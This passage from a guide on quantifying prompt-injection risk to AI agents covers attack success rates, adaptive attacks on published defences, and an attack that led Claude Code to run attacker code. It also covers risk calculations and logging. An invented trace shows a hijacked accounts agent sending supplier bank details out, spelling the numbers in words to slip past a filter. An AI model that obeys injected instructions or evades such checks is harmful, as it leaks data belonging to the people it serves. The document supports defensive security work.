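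A low rate on this benchmark may not carry over to other kinds of work. PromptArmor, a security vendor, tested attacks on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, claims to be the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan also recorded successful attacks on that model, at a rate of 2.5%. The claim that attacks work in long tasks is more plausible, and is worth testing by a group that doesn't sell security products.

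### What repetition does to a small rate

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The hypothetical accounts agent faces campaigns of 15 attempts. A campaign would succeed about 7% of the time at the Arena's lowest success rate, 0.5% per attempt, and about 74% of the time at its highest, 8.5%.

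Real measurements do not follow the formula closely. Anthropic measured prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results. The last column of this table comes from a simple alternative model, which is explained below the table.

| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Measured | Two groups of scenarios |
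|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% | 63% |

One likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are easier to break than others. Suppose an attacker has about a 7.5% chance per attempt of breaking each of 63% of the scenarios, and can never break the other 37%. The average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%. After ten attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken 34% of them, and after a hundred, nearly all of the breakable 63%. If attempts are independent but scenarios differ, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the share of scenarios an attacker breaks, because extra attempts on an easy scenario add nothing once it is broken.

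A model with two groups of scenarios fits the measured values well, but with two adjustable numbers and only three points to fit, it could hardly do otherwise. Another explanation that would fit is that attempts depend on one another. An attacker who rewrites the same failing idea a hundred times has made closer to one attempt than a hundred, so the success rate levels off even if no scenario is safe.

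If 37% of scenarios really do resist attack, a company could find out what they have in common and design its agent's tasks accordingly. If the attacker ran out of ideas, a new attack could succeed in those scenarios too. Only results for each scenario under different kinds of attack can show which explanation is right.

The Arena shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of scenarios, but participants succeeded in 35%. The comparison is rough because participants did not spread their attempts evenly.

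Dependence between attempts can also make the formula underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the fifteenth try than on the first. For several models in the Arena, successes came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and reused it.

For the newer Claude Opus 5, the figures are 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15, where the formula predicts 3.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap, since any rate that rounds to 0.2% would give at least 2.2% after 15 independent attempts. The gap is modest, though, and a defender who used the formula would have overestimated the risk, which is the safer error. Measuring directly at the number of attempts that matters is better still. For the invented company that number is 15, so it should give its testers 15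 attempts at each scenario and record whether any of them worked.

### When a test finds no successes

A test can also end with no successful attacks at all. Suppose that n independent scenarios all resist. The highest failure rate that remains compatible with this at 95% confidence is the p for which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 129 scenarios, p is about 2.3%. (Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.) If the hypothetical accounts agent passed 129 independent tests of one attempt each, its failure rate could still be 2.3% per attempt, and at that rate about 29% of 15-attempt campaigns against it would succeed.

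Repeated runs of one attack scenario mostly repeat the same test, so counting them as independent trials makes the upper limit on the attack success rate (ASR) too low. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in the coding agent Claude Code that replaces approval requests with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and reported an ASR of 0.00%. Treating these as 720 independent trials would give an upper limit of 0.4%, but using the 72 scenarios as the sample size gives a limit of 4.1%.

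Even the 4.1% figure applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the 72. Heaton reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack for this particular agent, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. The attack began with an ordinary request to summarise a web page and contained no instruction to do harm. Each later step looked like a sensible way round a technical problem, until the agent ran the attacker's code.

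A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. Seven successes in ten runs, for example, would be consistent with anything from about 35% to 93%. Even 35% is more than eight times the 4.1% limit. The commissioned test's zero and Rehberger's 60% to 80% can both be correct, because the test measured resistance to a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger chose his attacks after studying the target.

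### Attackers who revise their methods

Nobody can list every attack that an adaptive attacker might devise, but a tester can imitate how an attacker devises them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

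The attacker works in a loop, proposing candidate injections, trying them on the defended model, scoring the results and using the scores to write the next batch. The proposals can come from a search program, a language model rewarded for success, calculations on the defended model's internal values, or people. The attacker's access ranges from full inspection of the model's internals to seeing only its final text. An outsider writing to a company's agent usually sees the final text at most.

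Two of the 12 defences resemble the content wrapper in OpenClaw. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. A fixed set of attacks from AgentDojo, a common benchmark of office-style tasks, succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time. An automated search for attacks raised the success rate to over 95% for both. In a separate competition, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

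Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether a defence can fail, not how much work it takes to break, so their rates of over 90% don't forecast what will happen to a deployed agent. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they count what a search finally achieves, not the candidates it discards along the way. Few criminals may be willing to spend days of computing time on one accounts mailbox, but how often such attacks will arrive belongs in the calculation of residual risk. It doesn't justify recording a 1% failure rate for a control that fails almost every time against someone who tries hard.

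All 12 defences work by instructing, training or filtering language models. A policy enforcement point works differently, since it checks the proposed action and does not need to recognise hostile text. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, which compares each tool call with rules about permitted tools and arguments. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and three groups of AgentDojo tasks:

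| Task group | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (mail and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the mean ASR to about a sixth under the standard attack. The adaptive attack targeted Progent's only language model component, which writes and updates the rules. It presented the malicious action as routine so that this model would permit it. On average, the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, perhaps because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

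The workspace row shows why a test needs a run without the control. The small model read the injections in its calendar but only answered the user's question, so Progent had nothing to stop. A tester who had run only the defended workspace tasks would have wrongly credited Progent with the perfect score. Without the workspace row, Progent lowers the mean from 38.7% to 6.4% under the standard attack, and its own failure rate is about 16%, the same as with the row included.

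With Progent, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Some of the improvement in security may come from the agent doing less.

The test supports the claim that fooling the model is not enough to defeat enforcement outside it, because the attacker also has to find a permitted route to the harmful action. It does not establish that such enforcement withstands adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tried one handwritten attack template on one weak model and a small selection of tasks. The most important gap, which they acknowledge, is that nobody tried to reach the attacker's goal using only actions that the rules already allow. Their work has not been peer reviewed, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on the same principle.

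### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Security vendors often advertise how many successful attacks they used to test or train an agent, but that number can be misleading. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a November 2026 study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

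The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and attacked it with three previously unseen methods. In the worst case for the version trained on the larger collection, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the other version. The tasks were all chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, so this was a small stress test and neither percentage is a typical failure rate. The version trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups tested.

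The researchers think repetition explains at least part of the gap. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in new words. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, so a tool can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Early in training, both collections stopped adding much that was new, according to the researchers' measure. The researchers haven't compared that measure with human judgement.

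Human attackers also reuse their attacks. The Arena's organisers removed only exact duplicates, and Dziemian and colleagues found a cluster of 63 remaining attacks that differed by little more than a few words. All 63 came from a single participant, and their shared template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Because of this repetition, the Arena's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The interval for tool use, 4.68% to 4.96%, is about as wide as tens of thousands of independent attempts would give, but many of the attempts were not independent.

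The proposed remedy, a system called PIPETTE, gives an attack tool an extra reward for succeeding with a technique it has not used before. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

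Reusing techniques also weakens the upper limit from a test in which no attack succeeded. If the 129 failed attacks on the hypothetical accounts agent were rewordings of ten techniques, a cautious tester would count them as ten results. The same formula then gives an upper limit of about 26% of techniques instead of 2.3% of scenarios. Even that limit assumes the tester picked the ten at random from all the techniques an attacker might use.

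## Turning failure rates into an estimate of residual risk

A failure rate applies only once an attack has arrived. To estimate residual risk, a company also needs to know how often attacks arrive and what a successful one costs. If an attack has to get past several controls in turn, the expected loss per year is

campaigns per year × P(first control fails) × P(second control fails, given that the first has failed) × … × loss per successful campaign

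The hypothetical accounts agent faces 12 campaigns a year. Suppose campaign-level tests show that 2% of campaigns hijack the agent, after both the mail filter and the model's own resistance have had their chance to stop them. The next control is the outbound rule, which blocks mail that would send ledger data to an unknown address. It misses 10% of such messages. A successful theft costs the company $500,000. With these invented numbers, the expected loss is

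12 × 0.02 × 0.10 × $500,000 = $12,000 a year

The expected loss of $12,000 a year is an average over rare, large losses. The company should expect 0.024 thefts a year, or about one every 42 years, so nearly 98% of years cost nothing and a year with a theft costs at least $500,000. A company that could easily pay $12,000 every year might not survive a single loss of $500,000, so the register should list the frequency and size of the loss next to the expected annual loss.

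### NIST SP 800-30 and FAIR

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) divides likelihood in a similar way. An organisation first assesses how likely an attacker is to start an attack, then how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has started, and then combines the two. NIST lets each organisation choose how to combine them, for example by multiplying probabilities or looking up a pair of labels in a table.

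NIST also warns that pairing each threat with a single vulnerability can cause problems, because one attack may exploit several weaknesses, and some can be exploited only after another has been. It suggests using threat scenarios, which are sequences of events that end in harm. The warning applies to a risk register in which each row links one technique to one control. The formula must cover the whole path from the supplier's mail to the outgoing message, so the filter and the outbound rule should share one calculation, even though each has its own row.

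Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for expressing security risk in money. The Open Group, an industry consortium, maintains the method, and its *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. An analyst calculates the frequency by multiplying the number of times attackers act (threat event frequency) by the chance that an action leads to a loss (vulnerability). For the invented company, the threat event frequency is 12 and the vulnerability is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%.

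The attack count and the failure rate have to use the same unit. The accounts agent faces 180 hostile attempts a year, spread over 12 campaigns. An analyst who multiplied the 180 attempts by the 0.2% failure rate per campaign would get an expected loss of $180,000 a year, which is 15 times too high.

FAIR divides loss into six forms: lost productivity, the cost of responding, replacement of what was damaged, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. Some costs, such as the investigation, follow directly from the theft. Others depend on how outsiders react, such as whether a supplier sues over its leaked bank details. The Open Group notes that most losses involving information systems are small but a few are very large, so a single figure like $500,000 leaves out a lot of variation.

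The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* advises analysts to use the most direct evidence they have. A company with years of records of thefts through its agent could calculate the frequency of theft from them, without using failure rates, but few companies are likely to have such records. A sponsored article in SC Media, written after April 2026, describes the threat as still mostly theoretical, with no widely known catastrophe at a large enterprise. Companies without such records have to build their estimate from attack frequency and control tests.

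### Why layered controls fail together

The $12,000 estimate depends on the outbound rule stopping 90% of thefts by attackers who have already beaten the model. If those attackers also beat the outbound rule half the time, the expected loss is five times as large:

12 × 0.02 × 0.50 × $500,000 = $60,000 a year

This can happen even if the company has measured both controls correctly. Suppose one campaign in ten comes from a skilled attacker, who hijacks the agent 20% of the time, while the other nine never succeed. The average hijack rate is then 2%. Suppose also that skilled attackers' outgoing messages get past the outbound rule 50% of the time, and other attackers' messages about 5.6% of the time. A tester who tries the outbound rule separately against messages from all ten campaigns will measure an average failure rate of 10%. But in real attacks, only the skilled attackers reach the outbound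 rule, and it fails against them half the time.

Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will search for the few that still succeed. This seems too strong for someone who sends one careless email and gives up, but it fits an attacker who keeps trying. That attacker can also search for a way past the outbound rule. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for attackers changing their timing, target, resources or method in response to a control.

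Controls can also share a weakness. If an attacker takes over a real supplier's mailbox, the filter may accept the message because of its sender, and the outbound rule may allow the reply because the address is on the list of known contacts. Two controls that use similar language models may misclassify the same disguised request. One administrator's mistake can switch off both. NIST lists unrecognised dependencies like these among the main sources of uncertainty in a risk assessment.

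FAIR's second way to estimate vulnerability makes the problem easier to see. The analyst ranks attackers by capability on a percentile scale and places each control on the same scale, according to the share of attackers it can resist. A loss occurs when the attacker's capability exceeds the control's strength. Here, the model and filter resist the weakest 98% of campaigns, and the outbound rule resists the weakest 90%. Anyone strong enough to beat the model and filter would then always beat the outbound rule, and the expected loss would be $120,000 a year. An analyst who drew a new random attacker for each control would treat the controls as independent and get $12,000 again.

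The $120,000 estimate is too high if getting past the two controls takes different skills. The Open Group notes that an attacker may be good at one kind of attack and poor at another. Someone who writes persuasive injections may know little about hiding data in an attachment. Still, $120,000 is a useful upper limit, because it is the expected loss if the outbound rule does nothing after a hijack.

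The company can narrow the range by testing the outbound rule only on attacks that have already hijacked the agent. This takes many attacks, because at a 2% hijack rate, 1,000 test campaigns would produce only about 20 hijacks. If 10 of those got past the outbound rule, the rule's true failure rate could be from about 27% to 73%, for an expected loss of roughly $33,000 to $87,000 a year.

An easier test assumes that the model has already been hijacked. The tester takes the model's place, sends tool calls directly and tries to get ledger data out. The SC Media article likewise advises assuming that the attacker has compromised the model and relying on controls outside it. The test may overstate the failure rate, since a tester with full control can send calls that no injected email could induce, but overestimating risk is usually better than underestimating it.

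In FAIR, a risk is "fragile" if losses are rare despite frequent attacks only because a single preventive control is working. If the accounts agent's outbound rule fails whenever the model does, the company effectively has one control, and the register should mark the row as fragile even though it lists two. FAIR calls a risk "unstable" if losses are rare only because attacks are rare.

### What a working signal is worth

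So far the calculation assumes that nobody notices a theft in time to limit the damage. Suppose the company's failure signal catches 80% of thefts early enough to avoid 90% of the loss. A theft caught early costs $50,000, a theft caught late costs $500,000, and the average is $140,000. The expected annual loss falls by 72%:

| State of the failure signal | Outbound rule fails 10% of the time after a hijack | Outbound rule fails 50% of the time after a hijack |
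|---|---|---|
| Working all year | $3,360 | $16,800 |
| Dead for three months of the year | $5,520 | $27,600 |
| Dead all year | $12,000 | $60,000 |

If the detection signal fails unnoticed, the register still shows $3,360 or $16,800, while the company faces $12,000 or $60,000 with the same attackers and preventive controls. A health signal that reports the failure within a day keeps the true figure close to the recorded one.

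A dead signal also reduces the number of known thefts. FAIR's definitions make it easy to mistake this for lower risk, because The Open Group counts a loss event only once someone has observed it. Until then, a theft can count as a threat event, the same category as a failed attack. An estimate of residual risk should include thefts that the company is likely to miss, even if those definitions work for accounting.

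FAIR has no separate category for detective controls because they can help in several ways. Visible monitoring may deter an attacker, an early alert may let someone stop the theft, and a later alert may limit the loss. The 90% in the example is plausible only if the damage grows over time. For instance, if the attacker plans to use stolen invoice details to redirect payments, a quick warning to suppliers can prevent most of the loss, but an alert even a minute after the theft prevents much less if the data is valuable as soon as it leaves.

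The 80% may also be too high, because attackers skilled enough to beat the model and the outbound rule may be better at avoiding the signal too. If the signal catches only 40% of their thefts, the expected loss in the $60,000 case falls to $38,400 rather than $16,800. The detection rate therefore also needs to be conditional, measured on attacks that got past every earlier control.

### Replacing single values with ranges

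Each input so far has been a single number, but The Open Group recommends using a range that the analyst is 90% confident contains the true value. To check their confidence, analysts imagine choosing between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if the true value falls within the range, and the second wins if a wheel with 90% of its area painted black stops on black. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel should widen the range.

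FAIR analysts usually combine ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input and calculates the result. A shortcut works if each input follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed shape often used for quantities that can be many times larger than usual. Suppose each range extends from its middle value by a factor of f in both directions, so that a middle value of 12 with a factor of 6 gives a range of 2 to 72. The range for the product then extends by a factor of F, where

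(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + …

The next table applies this to the accounts agent, without counting any benefit from detection. The ranges are invented, like the values they replace. The third column shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their middle values, and the last column gives each input's share of the sum in the formula.

| Input | Middle value and 90% range | Annual loss across the range | Share of uncertainty |
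|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 12 (2 to 72) | $4,500 to $161,000 | 38% |
| Loss per theft | $500,000 ($100,000 to $2.5 million) | $5,400 to $134,000 | 31% |
| Hijack chance per campaign | 2% (0.5% to 8%) | $6,700 to $107,000 | 23% |
| Outbound failure after a hijack | 22% (10% to 50%) | $12,000 to $60,000 | 8% |

The median estimate is about $27,000 a year, with a 90% range of about $1,500 to $484,000. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would give a range of $100 to $7.2 million, but the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. The mean is about $126,000, nearly five times the median, because a few very bad combinations raise it. An "expected loss" entry in a risk register should therefore be labeled as the median or the mean.

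Attack frequency contributes the most uncertainty because it has the widest range. A real company may choose different ranges and get a different ranking of inputs. Frequency will still often have one of the widest ranges, because a company can test its controls as often as it likes but can't count attackers it never noticed.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. The Open Group makes the same assumption for FAIR's risk factors, but that assumption may be wrong here. A company with more valuable data may attract both more attackers and better ones, in which case frequency, hijack rate and loss would all be high together. That would make the true range wider than the one above.

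Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a better outbound rule costs $20,000 a year and cuts the failure rate after a hijack from 50% to 10%. With the middle values for hijack chance and loss, the rule saves $4,000 per campaign, so it pays for itself if the company faces more than five campaigns a year. Under the invented range, the chance of that is about 79%. The Open Group calls an estimate "usefully precise" when more precision would not change the decision. Here, the company doesn't need to know whether the true number of campaigns is 12 or 40, because the rule pays for itself either way.

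If the failure signal works, though, much of that saving disappears, because the company would have limited most of those losses anyway. The new rule then saves $1,120 per campaign and pays for itself only if there are more than about 18 campaigns a year, which has roughly a 36% chance of happening. Whether the rule is worth buying therefore depends partly on how much the company trusts its signal.

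### How often attacks arrive

Public data on attack frequency comes mostly from the web, where researchers can search for hidden instructions at scale. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. Researchers searched for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI", had the Gemini model judge whether the text looked out of place, and then reviewed the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

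Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to improve a company's standing in AI summaries, or requests that AI agents stay away. A few were meant to steal data or destroy files, but they looked more like experiments than serious attacks. The malicious category still grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would roughly triple in a year, but one three-month change is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

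*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts that Google's post lacks. It reports about 15,300 confirmed injections on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion URLs analysed, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, smaller models followed injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Models complied less often when the page kept its structure.

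If an agent read 1,000 random pages a day, it would encounter three or four pages with injections a year. That number is a poor estimate for a risk register because it includes pranks and requests not to copy a site's content, and because few agents choose pages at random. It also covers only chance contact, such as an agent happening to read a public page that contains a hidden instruction. The Open Group distinguishes this from contact in which an attacker seeks out a target, for example by writing to a particular company's accounts address.

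Neither study therefore supports the invented figure of 12 email campaigns a year. Google's study also missed most social media and any attack that avoids well-known phrases. For the accounts agent, the best available evidence would be hostile messages found in its own mail, with an allowance for those the company missed. A 32% increase would raise 12 campaigns to about 16, a small change compared with a range of 2 to 72. The company knows much less about the current level of attacks than about its recent growth, so it should use the web studies to justify a wide range and revise that range as it collects its own records.

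### Matrices and severity scores

Many companies avoid this arithmetic by rating likelihood and impact on scales such as low to high and looking up the result in a matrix, as OpenClaw's threat model does. These scales are ordinal, so they rank risks without showing how far apart they are. In an influential 2008 critique, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

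Suppose "medium" likelihood starts at 0.1 events a year and "medium" impact runs from $100,000 to $1 million. A risk with 0.09 events a year and a loss of $950,000 per event has low likelihood and medium impact. A risk with 0.12 events a year and a loss of $110,000 per event is medium on both scales, so the matrix ranks it higher. Yet the first has an expected loss of $85,500 a year and the second only $13,200. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard misranks fuel leaks in a similar way.

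Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as low, and the two add up to 0.75. A risk with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium, although frequency times severity is only 0.09. A risk with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low, although the product is 0.14. Under these assumptions, no "medium" risk is larger than a "low" one. Security teams may well face the same pattern, with many clumsy injections that do little harm and a few careful thefts that do a lot.

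OWASP is developing a more detailed score for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. According to the security vendor Spektion, AIVSS combines the CVSS score with an agentic risk score, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor, so that the result reflects what the agent can do and access. The agentic risk score covers ten factors that can make a flaw more dangerous in an agent.

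A severity score can help a team decide which of several hundred flaws to fix first, but it isn't an annual loss, so the team can't compare it with the $20,000 price of a new control. A flaw that scores 8 also isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4. OWASP includes a caveat about this difference between ordinal and interval scales in version 0.8 of AIVSS. AIVSS is still at an early stage, and anyone who uses its scores should include that caveat.

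### When the data are thin

The best argument for ordinal scores is that companies often lack the data for anything better. NIST considers a qualitative assessment with only a few factors appropriate when information about threats and controls is vague. It also warns that a calculation loses rigour when guesses are hidden in it, and that the expert time may cost more than the result is worth. A manager who sees "$12,000" may not realise that the 12 campaigns used to calculate it are a guess, while "medium" is more clearly a judgement.

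Advocates of ranges reply that "medium" contains the same guess in a form nobody can check. An analyst who believes the chance of a hijack is between 15% and 35% can record that range. On a scale where 1 covers up to 20% and 2 covers 21% to 40%, the analyst has to choose one score and discard part of what they know. The Open Group also argues that analysts usually know more than they think. For example, someone with no idea how many plays Shakespeare wrote can estimate how many years he worked and how many plays he wrote each year, then multiply the two.

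The advocates have the stronger case for the accounts agent, mainly because a range can be wide enough to show how uncertain the estimate is. The range of 2 to 72 campaigns did that, and it was still enough to judge whether a new control was likely to be worth the money, which would not have been possible with a label. NIST's concern about buried guesses is a good reason to show where each range came from, which the register's evidence field already requires.

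A company can add a simple label after the calculation if managers want one. The Open Group gives an example scale on which $10,000 to $99,999 a year is "low". Both $12,000 and $60,000 would get that label, which would hide the fivefold difference between independent and dependent controls. The 90% range of $1,500 to $484,000 spans three of the scale's five labels, so any label should appear with the range.

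### Recent attempts to quantify AI risk

Research from 2025 offers security teams more methods than figures. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) suggests mathematical models such as Monte Carlo simulation, event trees and Bayesian networks. An event tree lays out the same sequence of successes and failures as the loss formula. A Bayesian network can also include a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, that raises the failure rate of several controls at once.

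Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used expert judgment to fill gaps in the data in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They gave experts results from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and asked them to estimate probabilities in an attack scenario. In their illustration, an expert who learns that a model can solve a particular task raises their estimate of the chance of success at one step by 5%. They describe this as a promising pilot and stress that capabilities are only indicators of risk.

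*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this further. Because its models need thousands of estimates, it replaces most of the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answers in the role of various cybersecurity experts. One human expert then reviewed all the estimates of how much AI would help attackers, looking for implausible ones. This can catch absurd values, but a plausible estimate can still be wrong by a factor of five, as the two figures for the accounts agent illustrate.

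Both studies concern attackers who use AI, so a company can't copy their probabilities into a register of attacks on its own agent. The approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is more useful. The researchers start from historical frequencies and ask specialists to review each scenario. To test one reviewer, they secretly replaced three of the twelve probabilities he was due to assess with false ones, and gave false reasons for them. A company could run the same test before it relies on an expert's approval of its estimates. If the expert accepts an invented attack frequency, their approval of the real one is weak evidence that it is right.

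## Building the record: what to log, where, and how to join it

The failure signal for the hypothetical accounts agent's mail filter uses three records: the mail server's list of sent messages, the ledger's query log and the list of supplier contacts. None of them identifies a theft by itself. A message to a stranger isn't enough evidence, because the agent writes to new contacts every week. An analyst has to trace the message to the ledger query that supplied its contents, and then to the email that prompted the query. This is possible only if the company logged all of these events with a shared identifier.

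### Six places to record one task

Suppose again that a supplier asks whether the company has paid an invoice. The client sends the model's tool calls to a tool gateway, a server that forwards them to the ledger and the mail system. The policy enforcement point, which often runs inside the gateway, checks each call. An identity provider issues the credential that gives access to the ledger. The operating system's kernel starts processes and opens files and connections on the agent's machine. Traffic leaves the company through a network exit, which for email is the mail server.

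| Observation point | What it records | What it misses | What a hijacked agent can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client and model calls | Prompts, content read, replies, requested tool calls | What a tool does after the call | The text of replies and arguments; everything, if the attacker can run code in the client |
| Tool gateway | Name, arguments and result of each call it forwards | Local tools, and the content that prompted the call | The arguments only, if the gateway runs on another machine |
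| Policy enforcement point | The decision, the rule behind it and any approver | Calls that take another route; harm in calls it allows | The arguments only, as with the gateway |
| Identity provider | Which account received a credential, when and with what rights | What the agent did with the credential | Nothing, though it can reuse a credential without creating a new entry |
| Kernel | Processes, files and connections on one machine | The reason for an action, and events on other machines | Nothing, unless the attacker gains administrator rights |
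| Network exit | Destination, time and size; for mail, the message too | The contents of most encrypted traffic | Its own messages, but not the log |

The last column depends on what the attacker controls. A hijacked model that can only request tool calls can't change the identifiers and timestamps that the client adds. An attacker who can run code on the agent's machine may be able to stop the client's logging or write false entries. The attack on OpenClaw described earlier ended with code execution, so for an agent that can run commands, at least one record has to come from another machine.

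The identity provider's log can distinguish sessions only if they use different credentials. If the accounts agent uses one credential all day, the log has a single entry for 1,000 sessions. Issuing a new credential for each session lets an analyst match a ledger query to the session that made it.

### The fields of a useful record

A record of the agent's work needs these fields:

- A trace identifier for the task, and a session identifier if several tasks belong to one conversation.
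- The model version and the prompt version. The model should be the one that answered, which can differ from the one the client requested.
- The source of each piece of content in the prompt, such as a sender, a web address or a memory entry. A memory entry also needs the identifier of the trace that created it.
- The tool's name and the arguments of the call, with a fingerprint of the tool's description so that a later change is visible.
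- The policy decision and the version of the rule that produced it.
- The approver, if there was one, and the text that the person saw before approving.
- An identifier for the credential, but never the credential itself.
- The final destination, as recorded at the exit.

The next table shows a shortened trace in which the accounts agent's controls all fail. Every value is invented.

| Time | Recorded by | Event in trace 7c1e |
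|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Client | Reads email m-881 from a supplier; filter verdict: clean |
| 09:14:03 | Client | Calls the model with prompt version 31 and email m-881 |
| 09:14:05 | Identity provider | Issues credential c-552 with read access to the ledger |
| 09:14:06 | Gateway | Ledger query for invoice 20417; 1 row; credential c-552 |
| 09:14:09 | Gateway | Ledger query for supplier bank details; 25 rows; credential c-552 |
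| 09:14:21 | Enforcement point | Mail call to an address outside the contact list; rule 12 finds no ledger data; allowed; no approver |
| 09:14:21 | Kernel | Client connects to the gateway and starts no other process |
| 09:14:22 | Mail server | Sends message s-330 to the same address |

Rule 12 searches outgoing mail for account numbers but misses these because the hijacked model has spelled them out in words. Each row looks acceptable by itself, including the rule's decision. Together, the rows show that a question about one invoice led to a query for 25 suppliers' bank details and then to a message to an unknown address. Detection rules can test for this kind of combination. The trace also leads back to email m-881, so the company can search other sessions for the same text.

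To join the rows, the client attaches the trace identifier to each call it sends to the gateway. Many identity providers and mail servers have no field for that identifier, so the gateway should also log the credential's identifier and the message identifier that the mail server returns. Timestamps are a poor substitute because sessions overlap. If each session lasts a minute and all 1,000 arrive within an eight-hour day, about two are open at any moment, and a ledger query could often belong to either.

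A trace shows which content was in the prompt, but not which part caused the action. If the prompt contained three emails, an analyst could rerun the task with a different one removed each time to see whether the agent still takes the action. Each version needs several runs because the model's output varies. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, lists "semantic provenance" and a common trace format among the field's open challenges.

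### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record and send telemetry. Its basic unit is the span, which records one timed operation, along with a trace identifier and usually the identifier of the span that started it. Its conventions give each field an agreed name, so a detection rule can work on records from different products.

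OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for one run of an agent. The span can include the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier, the source of any retrieved data, and the number of tokens used. It has separate fields for the model the client requested and the model that responded.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each tool call its own span. The only required fields are the operation name and, if the call fails, an error type. The tool's name and description are recommended, while the arguments and results are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. With the default settings, the sample trace would show two ledger queries and an email, but not which records the agent requested or where it sent them.

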